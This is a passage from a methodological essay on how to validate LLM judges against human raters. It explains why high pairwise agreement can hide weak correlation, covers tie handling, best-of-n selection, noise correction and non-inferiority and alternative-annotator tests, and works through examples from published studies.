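| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

All three models were better than GPT-4 at judging whether a message explained what had changed, but worse at judging whether it explained why. None beat the original judge on more than four of the nine criteria.

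The results show that validating an older judge doesn't validate its replacement. They aren't enough to conclude that these models understand code less well than GPT-4, because the models ran with the prompts that had worked best for the older judges, and different prompts might suit them better. A model may also apply a stricter but reasonable standard of conciseness.

### Who the humans are

Even a fair comparison can be easy to pass if the humans are unreliable. Suppose crowd workers are each right 60 percent of the time on yes/no questions. They would agree with each other 52 percent of the time, and a judge that was right 65 percent of the time would agree with them slightly more often, at 53 percent. Even a perfect judge would agree with each worker only 60 percent of the time. Real crowd workers can be about this unreliable, as Wu and Aji's were. A judge that matches their level of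 agreement might be no more accurate than they are.

Code readability is a similar case, although the raters were computer science students. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* also proposes a score called Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which helps to show how low the bar is. For each record, let C be the average distance between two humans' ratings, J the average distance between the judge's rating and a human's, and R the average distance between a random rating and a human's. Then

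HCA = Σ w(R − J) / Σ w(R − C)

The weight w is R − C, or zero if that is negative, so records on which people agree count the most. A judge scores 0 if it does no better than random ratings, and 1 if it is as close to individual humans as they are to each other. If three people all give a record a 5 on a five-point scale and random ratings are equally likely to be any score, R is 2, C is 0 and the weight is 2. If they give it a 1, a 3 and a 5, their ratings are further from each other on average than random ratings are from theirs, so the weight is 0.

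On readability, small open models with about 7 billion parameters scored between 0.61 and 0.79, and the older Claude 3 Sonnet scored 1.01. On the content adequacy of Java summaries, where humans agreed far more closely, no judge scored above 0.59, and the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama scored 0.06. The students' readability ratings were so scattered that random ratings were nearly as close to them as the students' ratings were to each other, so the small models probably scored well without being exceptional judges.

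Comparing the judge with experts doesn't guarantee a demanding standard either. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, two expert annotators had a kappa of 0.54 when they labelled what happened to a model's original claim after a user disputed it, and the judge had a kappa of 0.52 with one of them. The paper suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the fine distinctions between the labels, which seems right. But the judge's errors are no smaller because experts make similar ones, and a study that depends on this label has a noisy measurement whichever rater it uses.

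The human agreement a judge has to match can also be unusually high when researchers label the data themselves, as Jain and colleagues did, and as members of the research group did for *EUDAIMONIA*. People who helped to write the instructions, or who work together, are likely to interpret them in the same way. This may be why Zheng and colleagues agreed with each other on MT-Bench more often than their recruited experts did. A judge that falls short of such a group might still do as well as any annotator a later user could hire. Close agreement within the group also doesn't show that its members react as ordinary users would, which matters if the question is whether a chatbot's praise feels excessive.

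Readers can examine these questions only if they have the individual ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* recommends that benchmarks publish every rater's scores along with the pooled label. Anonymous rater codes would help too. The code-summary data contain all three scores for each summary but don't show which rater gave each one, so readers can't check whether one careless annotator lowered the human baseline.

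## How high pairwise agreement can hide weak record-level correlation

A judge can agree with humans on 84 percent of text pairs and still be poor at scoring individual texts, but only for some kinds of pairs. Suppose a researcher draws pairs at random from the whole sample, nobody calls a tie, and the judge and the human put 84 percent of the pairs in the same order. Kendall's tau is then 2 × 0.84 − 1, or 0.68. If the two sets of scores are jointly normal, Pearson's r follows from tau:

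r = sin(πτ / 2)

A tau of 0.68 corresponds to an r of about 0.88, which is a strong correlation. The table gives the conversion for other levels of agreement.

| Random pairs in the same order | Kendall's tau | Pearson's r, normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 84% | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The last column is only a rough guide for scores from 1 to 5, which produce many ties, but it shows how weak some reported correlations are. An r of 0.3 means that the judge and the human order about 60 percent of random pairs the same way, compared with 50 percent by chance. Chiang and Lee's taus of 0.12 to 0.43 would correspond to an r of 0.19 to 0.63.

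So a critic who says that 0.84 hides a weak correlation has to explain how the compared pairs differ from random ones. The texts in each pair may come from systems of very different quality, the analysis may have dropped the close pairs as ties, or many of the pairs may have an obvious winner.

### Two systems and no skill within either

Suppose systems A and B each write many texts, and a human and an LLM judge score them. Both raters score A's texts 1.92 points higher than B's on average. Within each system, each rater's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's scores are independent of the human's, so the judge can't tell A's good texts from its bad ones.

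If one text is drawn at random from each system, the difference between the human's two scores has a mean of 1.92 and a standard deviation of √2. The human therefore prefers A's text with probability Φ(1.92 / √2), or about 0.91, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The judge prefers A's text with the same probability. They agree if both prefer A's text (0.91² ≈ 0.83) or both prefer B's (0.09² ≈ 0.01), for a total probability of about 0.84.

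Kappa doesn't necessarily reveal the problem, because it depends on how the choices are labeled. If the texts appear in random order and the labels are "left" and "right", each label is correct half the time, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.68. If the labels are "A" and "B", chance agreement is itself 0.84 and kappa is 0. Zero is the better description here, because a judge that always chose A without reading anything would agree with the human 91 percent of the time, more often than this judge does.

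A correlation over all the texts is also misleading, though less so. With equal numbers of texts from each system, the two systems' means lie 0.96 above and below the overall mean. The covariance between judge and human is 0.96², or 0.92, and each set of scores has a variance of 1.92, so r is 0.48, all of it due to the gap between the systems. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps.

| Gap between systems | Agreement, one text from each system | Agreement, two random texts | r over all texts | r within each system |
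|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 64% | 57% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1.92 | 84% | 67% | 0.48 | 0 |
| 3 | 97% | 73% | 0.69 | 0 |

Agreement would have been lower, at 67 percent, if the pairs had been drawn at random, because half of them would have contained two texts from the same system, and the judge only guesses between those. Researchers comparing A with B have little reason to include such pairs. The judge does identify the better system, but it would be useless for finding A's best text.

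### Dropping the close pairs

Ties can raise the agreement rate even when there is only one system. Suppose the judge's scores correlate with the human's at 0.5. If both sets of scores are normally distributed and have no ties, the two agree on which text is better in 67 percent of random pairs. A judge with a coarse scale gives the same score to texts it would otherwise separate by a small margin, and the analysis usually leaves those pairs out. Agreement rises to about 80 percent if only the third of pairs with the largest gaps in the judge's scores remain, and to 84 percent if only a fifth remain, although the correlation between the underlying scores is still 0.5.

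A reanalysis by Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, gives a real example, although it involves no human ratings. The judge is GPT-4.1-nano, and the reference scores come from GPT-5. On 480 answers to questions from Chatbot Arena, the correlation between the two models' scores was 0.390. Sood then compared which of two answers each model had scored higher. The judge agreed with GPT-5 in 73.6 percent of the pairs where the judge's own two scores differed.

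The pairwise comparisons come from the judge's scores, so they can't contain any information that the scores don't, although Sood concludes that the judge is better at comparing answers than at scoring them. The judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61 percent of the answers, and the published figures imply that it tied on about 40 percent of pairs. Counting each tie as half a match lowers the agreement from 73.6 to 64.1 percent. If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.39 would predict about 63 percent agreement, so nearly all of the apparent advantage of pairwise comparison comes from leaving out the ties.

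Sood also compared pairs of answers to the same question, one from a base system and one from another system. The judge tied on 23 of the 49 pairs and matched the oracle on 22 of the other 26, or 84.6 percent, which is very close to the 0.84 figure.

| Compared with the base system | Pairs | Ties | Judge matches oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the base system | 14 | 12 | 0 of 2 |
| The same task with a different prompt | 15 | 9 | 4 of 6 |
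| A deliberately unhelpful system | 20 | 2 | 18 of 18 |

Without the unhelpful system, the judge was right on four pairs and wrong on four. Eight pairs are too few to show that it was guessing, but the 84.6 percent is little evidence that it could do more than recognise an unhelpful answer. Sood points out that the judge's ties were mostly between systems that were close, and treats this as information an evaluation should keep, which is a good reason to report the ties next to the 84.6 percent.

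### Choosing the best of several answers

The weakness matters most when a judge chooses between answers to the same prompt. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and the judge picks one to show the user. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four serious answers, all from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. The highest-scoring answer won, with ties broken at random.

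| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all answers | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Pairs the judge tied | 66.5% |
| Same order as the reference, untied pairs | 67.6% |
| Same order, with ties counted as half | 55.2% |
| Judge picked the best of four | 31.6% |
| Share of the possible gain recovered | 21.0% |

The last row shows how much the judge's choices improved quality over random choice, as a share of the improvement from always choosing the answer with the highest reference score. GPT-5 achieved about a fifth of that improvement. It found the best answer 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choice.

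The within-prompt correlation removes each prompt's average from both sets of scores. Some prompts drew good answers from every system and others drew poor ones, and a judge that notices this gets a better overall correlation without being any better at choosing. How much this contributes can be worked out by splitting the correlation into two parts:

r = √(B_J × B_R) × r_between + √(W_J × W_R) × r_within

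B_J and B_R are the shares of the judge's and the reference's variance that lie between prompts, and W_J and W_R are the shares within prompts. Landesberg reports between-prompt shares of 74 percent for the judge and 81 percent for the reference, so the within-prompt shares are 26 and 19 percent. The within-prompt part of the 0.47 correlation is therefore √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts had better answers overall.

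Results on a set of mathematics problems support this explanation. The reference there was whether each answer was correct, and only 30 percent of the variance in correctness lay between prompts. The overall and within-prompt correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30, as the formula implies. Landesberg also ran five other judges on 500 of the Arena prompts. All five had a higher correlation overall than within prompts, though the drop need not be large with a good judge. The correlations varied widely, from 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts for GPT-5.2 to 0.31 and 0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B.

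In the main test, the overall correlation made GPT-5 look better than it was, while its agreement on pairs was unimpressive. Both measures were flattering after Landesberg added a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, which raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and agreement on untied pairs from 67.6 to 88.2 percent. GPT-5 was no better at telling the four serious answers apart, but it got 98.2 percent of the new pairs right.

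Only four of the ten possible pairs per prompt include the unhelpful answer. But the published rates imply that these easy pairs make up about two-thirds of the pairs counted, because many of the others were ties. If easy pairs had made up 54 percent of the counted pairs, the same judge's agreement would have been exactly 0.84.

Landesberg describes the reference scores only as stored labels released with the data, so they may not be human ratings. The arithmetic is the same whoever gave the scores, but the 0.47 isn't necessarily GPT-5's correlation with people.

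### Comparisons can work where scores fail

A model's scores and its direct comparisons are separate outputs, and one can be good while the other is poor. Landesberg asked GPT-5 to directly compare 7,000 pairs of answers that it had already scored.

| Method | Ties | Agreement on untied pairs | Gain recovered, best of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

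When the scores tied a pair but the reference did not, direct comparison gave a verdict 98 percent of the time and was right in 78.5 percent of those cases. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that its scores did not show. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with an unhelpful answer, which raises the figures for both methods.

High pairwise agreement and weak correlation can appear in the same project when researchers validate a judge on direct comparisons, find agreement between 80% and 90%, and then ask the same model for scores from 0 to 100. The agreement is little evidence of how well those scores track human scores. Readers often see only one of the two checks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* notes that studies commonly assess continuous scores with a correlation and pairwise judgments with win rates, so the statistic reported depends on the format chosen.

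Switching from scores to pairwise comparisons doesn't always help. When Landesberg had judges compare every pair among four answers, the share of the gain they recovered fell from 26.2 to 12.3 percent for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8 to 68.6 percent for GPT-5 on 40. These tests are small, and GPT-5's 79.8 percent with scores is so far above the 21.0 percent in the main test that the two figures can hardly be measuring the same thing. The results are still a reason to test the selection method a project will use.

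### Systems of similar ability

Easy pairs also make judges that rank whole systems look better than they are. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, examined popular automatic benchmarks, most of which use an LLM judge to score models. Developers usually validate these benchmarks by showing that the benchmark rankings match the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. Xu and colleagues repeated this check, then kept only pairs of models whose benchmark scores differed by no more than the improvement that recent papers typically report. That limit was half a point for MT-Bench and two points for the other benchmarks in the table.

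| Benchmark | Tau, all models | Tau, close models | Close pairs in the human order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.196 | about 60% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.319 | about 66% |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.207 | about 60% |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.349 | about 67% |

The last column is converted from tau and ignores ties. By the same conversion, length-controlled AlpacaEval put about 93 percent of all model pairs in the human order, but only about six in ten of the pairs with the differences that researchers most often want to measure. The overall figure alone could therefore make the benchmark look more reliable than it is for those comparisons.

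Part of this drop would happen with any imperfect benchmark. The pairs are selected for having close benchmark scores, which is where the benchmark's ranking is least certain, and the human ranking is also less certain when models are nearly equal. Low agreement on close pairs thus doesn't mean that the judge has a particular defect. But Xu and colleagues are still right that a two-point improvement on such a benchmark is weak evidence that people would prefer the new model.

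WildBench's judge compares each model with three reference models, and the benchmark averages the results. For models less than two points apart, the average gave a tau of 0.455, while the individual references gave −0.429, −0.333 and 0. There were probably few such close pairs, so the exact values are uncertain, but they suggest that a single reference model can rank close models poorly even if its overall ranking looks good.

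These results are about systems, not single records. A benchmark averages hundreds of verdicts for each model, so two rankings can have a tau of 0.869 even if agreement on individual answers is weak.

### Weak correlation with reliable humans

Inconsistent human raters do not explain the low correlations of the two small judges that Tiwari (2026) tested in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, though they are often a possible explanation for such results. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and the correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.967. The answers came from a small GPT-2 model and covered facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. The two judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored every answer three times with the same rubric.

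| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human average | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average bias | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |

If the scores were normally distributed, an r of 0.34 would mean that Qwen2.5 7B ordered about 61 percent of answer pairs as the humans did. Two of the humans would order about 92 percent of pairs the same way. Both judges were almost perfectly consistent across runs, so averaging more runs wouldn't have helped.

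Tiwari shows that a weak record-level correlation can come from the judge itself, but the study didn't measure preference agreement, so it isn't an example of high agreement hiding a weak correlation. The result applies to small local models and provides little evidence about frontier judges. The human correlation is also unusually high for free text scored from 0 to 100, so few other studies will have human scores this consistent to compare a judge against.

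Random errors in the human scores can't explain high agreement alongside low correlation, because they lower both. If they reduce r to 0.3, they also reduce agreement on random pairs to about 60 percent. For agreement to be 0.84 while r is 0.3, the pairs used to measure agreement must differ in some way from the records used to compute the correlation.

### When the scores barely differ

A low correlation doesn't always mean the judge is bad, though. Correlation measures how well the judge's scores track differences between texts, so it can be low when the texts differ little. Suppose a judge's score equals the human score plus a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. If the human scores have a standard deviation of one point, r is 1 / √(1² + 0.5²), or 0.89. If nearly all the texts are good and the human scores have a standard deviation of only a quarter of a point, r falls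 to 0.45, even though the judge's errors are the same size.

*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a case like this. Entity alignment means deciding whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing, such as a film or a disease. The two authors and three LLM judges scored 102 pairs of entries on a ten-point scale. About half the pairs were matches.

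| Pairs | Average human score | Rank correlation, judge with humans |
|---|---|---|
| All 102 | – | 0.860 to 0.920 |
| 50 matches | 9.8 | 0.228 to 0.412 |
| 52 non-matches | 1.9 | 0.779 to 0.867 |

As in the two-system example, the overall correlation is high and the correlation inside a group is low. But the humans had given every match a high score, so their scores for matches varied little. Ravideshik and Kejriwal say that this alone would lower the correlation, and that the low correlation doesn't establish the bias they suspected in the judges. Claude Opus 4.7's scores differed from the humans' by only 0.23 points on average. For a yes/no decision about matches, this small difference is more informative than the low correlation among the matches.

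A weak record-level correlation is a problem only when the differences the judge misses matter. A user who only needs to know that two entries match loses nothing if the judge can't rank the matches. But in best-of-n selection, the judge may have to choose one of four good answers to give a user, so it needs to detect small differences between them.

Bunched scores can also combine high agreement on exact labels with a low correlation, as in the earlier case of yes/no labels split 90/10.

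Bunched scores can become an unchecked excuse for weak correlation. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge business advice from another model. To validate the judge, 16 managers scored, from 1 to 5, advice on ten scenarios.

| Criterion | Rank correlation | Judge's average | Managers' average |
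|---|---|---|---|
| Justification quality | 0.915 | 3.30 | 4.45 |
| Adherence to constraints | 0.898 | 3.20 | 4.66 |
| Agreement with the advice | 0.700 | 3.50 | 4.59 |
| Actionability | 0.530 | 4.10 | 4.61 |

Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute the low correlation for actionability to scores near the top of the scale. This could be right, but the averages don't establish it, because the managers' average for adherence to constraints was even higher and the correlation there was 0.898. The paper would need to show that the scores for actionability varied less. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, since each correlation uses ten pieces of advice. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.53 has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.87.

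### What a correlation leaves out

The same table shows the main limit of using correlation in place of agreement. On adherence to constraints, the judge's ranking was very close to the managers', but its average score was almost a point and a half lower. Across all four criteria, its score was within one point of the managers' average only 57.5 percent of the time. Adding a constant to every score the judge gives, or subtracting one, doesn't change the correlation, so the 0.898 does not reflect this difference in scores.

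Such a bias can leave a ranking unchanged, as it did for some of the trivia judges, but it matters if a company accepts any advice that scores at least 4. On adherence to constraints, the managers' average would pass and the judge's would fail. Subtracting the average difference can correct the bias, but only if that difference stays the same for other kinds of text, which is harder to establish than the difference itself.

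Rescaling a judge's scores can also raise their correlation with the reference scores without making the judge any better at choosing. Landesberg fitted a curve that converted each judge's scores to the reference scale. The overall correlation rose by about 23 percent on average, but the share of the gain recovered hardly changed. Because the curve never reversed the order of two scores, it couldn't make the judge prefer a different answer. If a paper adjusts a judge's scores and reports a higher Pearson's r, the improvement may therefore come only from the change of scale.

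Amidei and colleagues advised reporting correlation alongside agreement for human raters, and this advice also suits LLM judges. In the cases here, measuring agreement by how close the scores are shows that the low correlation for the entity matches is misleading, and it reveals a bias in the managers' ratings that their high correlation doesn't show.

Reporting both agreement and correlation isn't enough if the reader doesn't know what the correlation covers. *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (2025) lists ambiguous choices of correlation measure among the weaknesses of the usual checks on automatic metrics. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5's correlation with the reference was either 0.47 or 0.27, depending on what the correlation covered. The 0.27 is the relevant figure for choosing between answers to one prompt.

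Publishing preference agreement separately for close and distant pairs, with the share of ties in each group, would let readers detect most of the problems described so far. Three rows were enough to do this in Sood's small sample.

### Correcting for noise in the human scores

When human raters are inconsistent, researchers can estimate how well the judge would correlate with a much larger panel. The calculation starts with the average correlation between two human raters, r_H. If k raters score each record, the reliability of their average is

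R = k × r_H / (1 + (k − 1) × r_H)

Dividing the judge's correlation with the average human rating by √R gives the corrected correlation, which estimates the judge's correlation with the average of unlimited raters of the same kind. One human's correlation with that ideal average would be √r_H, so √r_H is the fair comparison for the judge's corrected correlation.

The table applies the formulas to an invented panel of three and to two of the studies above. The formulas are only approximate for the managers' figures, which are rank correlations over all 40 scores (ten pieces of advice, each scored on four criteria).

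| Panel | Two humans, r_H | Reliability of the average | Judge, as measured | Judge, corrected | One human, same reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 3 raters | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 16 managers | 0.158 | 0.75 | 0.715 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Tiwari's 9 raters, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.967 | 0.996 | 0.340 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

The correction makes a moderate difference for the managers and none for Tiwari's judge, whose weak correlation comes from the judge itself. It also changes how the managers' judge compares with a human. Ozturk Birim and colleagues compare the judge's 0.715 with the 0.158 between two managers, but as in earlier examples, only the judge benefits from a pooled reference. On equal terms, the judge's correlation is about twice that of one manager (0.83 against 0.40), rather than four and a half times. The managers agreed so little with each other that a single manager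 is a modest standard.

The correction, like the earlier model of rater accuracy, is valid only if there is a common answer and raters' errors around it are independent. When people rate how much they enjoyed a story, the corrected figure measures agreement with an average taste, which may not match any actual reader's.

If the judge and the humans all favour long answers, this shared preference raises their correlation, and dividing by √R raises it further. The formula treats everything raters have in common as correct.

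The reliability used to correct a correlation has to come from the same records and the same level of analysis as the correlation. In the entity-alignment study, the two annotators' scores correlated at 0.985 over all pairs, mostly because matches scored high and non-matches scored low. Using that figure to correct the correlation among matches alone would barely change it, although the annotators' scores for matches may be much less reliable than that.

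With a small panel, the correction can depend heavily on an uncertain estimate of the correlation between raters. If three raters correlate at 0.20, the correction multiplies the judge's correlation by 1.5. If they correlate at 0.10, the multiplier is 2. A sample of 50 records can't reliably distinguish those two cases. Corrected values can exceed 1, which usually means that the estimate of human reliability is too low. Researchers should therefore publish both the measured and corrected correlations, and include the uncertainty in r_H when they calculate the uncertainty of the corrected one.

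The same method can correct for random variation in the judge's scores, but this is seldom appropriate. If a project uses one judge score per record, its results will include that variation. The corrected correlation describes a judge whose scores are averaged over many runs, and researchers who plan to average scores this way can measure the correlation directly.

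## Tests for replacing a human rater

To show that a judge is as good as a human rater, a study needs to compare the two on the same records, set in advance how much worse the judge may be, and estimate how far its figures could be off by chance. Reporting an agreement rate of 0.84 with a citation does none of these.

### Sampling error at 0.84

If the records are independent, an agreement rate p measured on n of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of p.

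| Records | Margin of error at 0.84 | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.2 points | 0.74 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 7.2 points | 0.77 to 0.91 |
| 300 | 4.1 points | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 0.82 to 0.86 |

A study with 100 records can't distinguish agreement of 0.84 from the 0.81 that Zheng and colleagues found between humans. If 0.81 were known exactly, the study would need about 570 records for the confidence interval around 0.84 to exclude it. If 0.81 came from a separate sample of the same size, each sample would need about 1,230 records. Adding records helps more than collecting extra ratings of the same ones, because three people's ratings of one confusing story are not independent.

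The comparison is more precise when the judge and the human label the same records. Suppose that on 1,000 records the judge matches a reference label 84 percent of the time and a held-out human matches it 81 percent of the time. Both match it on 76 percent of records, only the judge on 8 percent, and only the human on 5 percent. The 3-point difference has a margin of error of 2.2 points, because only the 13 percent of records where just one of them matches add noise. With two separate samples of 1,000, the margin would be 3.3 points, so the judge's 3-point lead could be due to chance.

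### Showing that a judge is no worse

A small sample can miss a large difference, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that a judge equals humans, though researchers often conclude that it does. Suppose a judge matches the reference on 80 of 100 records and a held-out human matches it on 84. The judge alone is right on 8 records, and the human alone on 12. The difference is −4 points, with an interval from about −13 to +5. This isn't significant, but the judge could still be about 13 points worse.

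A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept, and the judge passes only if every value in the confidence interval is a smaller shortfall than that. With a margin of 10 points, the judge in the example fails on 100 records. If the same rates held on 1,000 records, the interval would be about −7 to −1, and the judge would pass even though it would also be significantly worse than the human. With a margin of 5 points, it would fail on both samples. The researchers have to choose the margin before they see the data, because otherwise they could see the −7 and justify a margin of 8 to let the judge pass.

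An equivalence test is stricter because the interval must also lie below an upper limit. It suits the claim that a judge behaves like a human. To justify replacing a human, showing that the judge is no worse is usually enough.

A small gap in agreement isn't enough to show that a judge matches human raters. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge's agreement with the annotators was 2.2 points below their agreement with each other. If the labels were yes/no, the published counts imply that the judge contradicted both annotators on 7 of the 90 responses and that the annotators disagreed on 10. The confidence interval for the gap then runs from about 9 points in the humans' favour to 4 or 5 points in the judge's. This is compatible with equal agreement, but the judge wouldn't pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points.

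### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this kind of comparison into a yes/no test. Like the matched human baseline, it compares the judge and a held-out human with the same remaining humans, but one record at a time. The test needs at least three human raters, and Calderon et al. recommend 50 to 100 records.

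1. Set one human aside. For each record, find the share of the remaining humans who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the human set aside. For numerical scores, use the distance from the remaining humans' scores instead.
2. Let ρ_J be the share of records on which the judge does at least as well as this human, and ρ_H the share on which the human does at least as well as the judge. A draw counts towards both.
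3. Choose a margin ε (epsilon), which credits the judge for being cheaper and faster. Test whether ρ_J is significantly greater than ρ_H − ε, using a one-sided paired t-test, or a test such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test if there are fewer than 30 records.
4. Do the same for every other human.
5. Correct for the number of tests. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins and remains valid when the tests depend on one another, as they do here because the humans serve as references for each other.
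6. Calculate the winning rate ω (omega), which is the share of humans against whom the judge passed. If ω is at least 0.5, the judge may replace a human rater.

The average advantage probability, ρ, is the average of ρ_J over all the humans. Calderon and colleagues use ρ to compare judges with each other and ω to decide whether a judge passes.

Suppose raters A, B and D answer "yes" on a single record, C answers "no" and the judge answers "yes". If we set C aside, the judge agrees with all three remaining humans and C agrees with none, so the judge wins. If we set A aside instead, the judge and A each agree with two of the remaining three, which is a draw.

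Now suppose that over 100 records the judge wins 9 times against a human, draws 75 times and loses 16 times. Then ρ_J is 0.84 and ρ_H is 0.91. The t statistic is

t = (ρ_H − ρ_J − ε) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the result per record, counting a loss as 1, a draw as 0 and a win as −1. Here s is about 0.50. With ε at 0.2, t is −2.6 and the p-value is about 0.005, so the judge passes. With ε at 0.1, t is −0.6, the p-value is about 0.27, and the judge fails. If the results were the same against all three members of a panel, ω would be 1.00 with the larger margin and 0 with the smaller one.

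A judge can have an advantage probability of 0.84, lose nearly twice as often as it wins, and still pass against every human. Calderon and colleagues say a pass shows that the judge is more likely than not to hold an advantage over human raters, but this is accurate only if the advantage includes the credit for lower cost (ε). When ε is above zero, this is a non-inferiority test, and a pass means that the judge is not worse by more than ε.

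### Ten datasets and six models

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, all from 2024. Llama and Mistral could not process images, so they were tested on only eight of the ten tasks. The table gives the results for a plain prompt with no examples.

| Dataset and task | Human raters | ε | Models that passed | Highest ρ |
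|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX, how two words are related | 8 crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 | 0.74 |
| LGBTeen, emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 | 0.77 |
| MT-Bench, better of two conversations | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 | 0.77 |
| Framing, questions about climate articles | 4 skilled raters | 0.15 | 5 of 6 | 0.92 |
| CEBaB-A, opinions in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 | 0.94 |
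| SummEval, quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 | 0.62 |
| 10K Prompts, quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 6 | 0.80 |
| CEBaB-S, star ratings of restaurants | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 | 0.90 |
| Lesion, features of skin lesions | 6 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 4 | 0.81 |
| KiloGram, descriptions of shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 | 0.61 |

In total, the models passed in 25 of 56 attempts. Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that models can sometimes replace humans is fair, but they list Lesion among the datasets on which almost all models passed, when only half did.

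Whether a model passed also depended on the question within a dataset. On the skin lesions, every model passed on colour features, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On emotional support, every model did well on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten criteria. Passing on a whole dataset therefore doesn't show that a model can replace human raters on every criterion in it.

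The prompt also affected the results. With four worked examples added, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini reached average winning rates above 0.5 on SummEval, where no model had passed without them. Asking the models to reason step by step made results worse in 45 percent of cases.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority label 68 percent of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 66 percent of the time. That is human-level by the usual comparison, but GPT-4o's winning rate was 0. A judge can fail a non-inferiority test because it is worse than the humans, or because the data are too few or too noisy to show that it isn't. The second explanation is possible here. Each comparison had only about two human votes, so setting one human aside usually left a single person as the reference, and each human had judged about 82 comparisons on average.

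### How much of the score comes from draws

The advantage probability counts a draw as a win, so it can be high even when the judge rarely does better than a human rater. One example is the 0.841 that Bamberger and colleagues report for GPT-5 mini on persuasive arguments. They used this measure instead of the winning rate because each of their 288 participants judged only 10 pairs of arguments, too few for a useful test of each person.

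The published figures are enough to estimate how many of those comparisons were draws. The judge sided with the human majority on 72 percent of pairs, and the majority averaged 65 percent of people across all pairs. The judge could lose only on the other 28 percent of pairs, and it lost 15.9 percent of all comparisons, so the majority on those pairs must have averaged about 57 percent. The majority on the pairs where the judge agreed with it must then have averaged about 68 percent. The judge won when it was in the majority and the participant wasn't, or about 0.72 × 0.32 = 23 percent of the time. The remaining 61 percent were draws, in which both chose the same argument.

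The same arithmetic gives approximate results for other possible judges of these 50 pairs.

| Judge | Wins | Draws | Losses | Advantage probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 23% | 61% | 16% | 84% |
| Another participant | 22% | 56% | 22% | 78% |
| A coin flip | 17% | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Always the majority choice | 35% | 65% | 0% | 100% |

A coin flip would do at least as well as a held-out human in two-thirds of comparisons, so the judge's 84 percent is less impressive than it sounds. If each draw counted as half a win, the judge would score about 53 percent, slightly above the 50 percent that would mean parity with a typical participant.

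Even this lead is uncertain, because the study had many people but few pairs of arguments. The 95 percent interval for a rate of 36 majority agreements in 50 pairs is roughly 60 to 84 percent, which includes the average person's 65 percent. Narrowing that interval much would require more pairs, since adding participants would mainly make the majority on each pair more certain.

Calderon and colleagues recommend the average advantage probability (ρ) partly because it applies to every kind of rating. Its values are hard to compare across tasks, though, because the share of draws varies. Gemini 1.5 Flash passed on KiloGram with a ρ of 0.61, while GPT-4o failed on MT-Bench with 0.77. Raters wrote free text for KiloGram, so exact draws were presumably rare.

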